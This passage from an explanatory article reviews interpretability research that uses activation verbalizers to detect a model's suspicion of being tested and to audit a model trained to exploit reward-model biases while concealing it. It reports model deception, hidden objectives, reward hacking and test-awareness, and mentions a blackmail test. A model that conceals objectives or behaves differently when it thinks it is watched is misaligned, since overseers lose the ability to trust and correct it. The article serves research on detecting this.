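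The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they do not estimate how strongly or how often the model believes it is being tested, partly because they depend on how many tokens are sampled. If each token independently had a 0.4% chance of producing a description that the grader flags, 18% of responses would count as aware with 50 tokens sampled, but only 4% would with ten. Sampling can also miss the relevant tokens. On the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because those remarks took up only a small part of a long response.

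Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They deny that the experiments show this state is a belief about being tested, because a state that represented artificial prompts or the layout of a benchmark would change in the same way. For example, one rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. This made the request more realistic, but it also removed the exam layout.

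Steering doesn't change the layout, so it is better evidence against that alternative. However, the researchers made the steering vector from a prompt that mentioned testing, so the vector may represent the topic of testing rather than the belief. The measure seems to respond to the topic at least sometimes. It flagged two of 50 real coding conversations at Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations.

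Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also included real conversations that had been flagged for harmful content, which can resemble safety tests. Awareness was low there too, so unpleasant content alone probably doesn't explain the results. They could test the layout explanation similarly, by measuring awareness on genuine requests that look like exam questions.

If researchers instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested, the question could lead it to notice clues it had not put together before, and a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbalizer is less likely to put new clues together or to lie, because it receives a single activation and is trained to convey as much of that activation as possible. Šekrst and Geld reply that a description complete enough to identify an activation may still be wrong about what the activation does.

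### Auditing models with planted objectives

Researchers can create a known answer by giving a model a hidden objective, much as others have implanted false beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had prepared in two stages. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so.

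An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved strangely, and succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the agent prompted one of the odd behaviours and found descriptions that linked it to known biases in reward models, some of which named the Oxford study.

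Because the researchers knew the objective, they could tell that these descriptions were correct. They couldn't confirm in the same way that an ordinary model suspected it was being tested. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. As in the tests with invented people, it might have reported its own knowledge instead of reading the activations. Some evidence against this comes from an autoencoder trained on a later layer. It started from the same weights and often mentioned particular biases, but it didn't mention reward models. This suggests that the descriptions depended at least partly on what each layer contained.

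Activation oracles avoid this problem when trained only on the original model. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training revealed the word, so these successes are better evidence that the information came from the activations.

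These audits show that verbalizers can find hidden information, but a failed search is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Even with an autoencoder, agents missed the planted objective at least 85% of the time. Training records were more useful when the agents knew where to look. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and adding an autoencoder did not help. Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually create them with narrow training that changes only a few behaviours.

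Training data can sometimes confirm what a description suggests, even in an ordinary model where nobody has planted the answer. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to English messages. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from replying in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

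Šekrst and Geld point out that this kind of confirmation is least available for the states where developers most want it, such as strategic deception or a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They recommend separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They also want researchers to report how often a verbalizer makes false claims about the input, and to assume that its claims about the model's reasoning are wrong at least that often.
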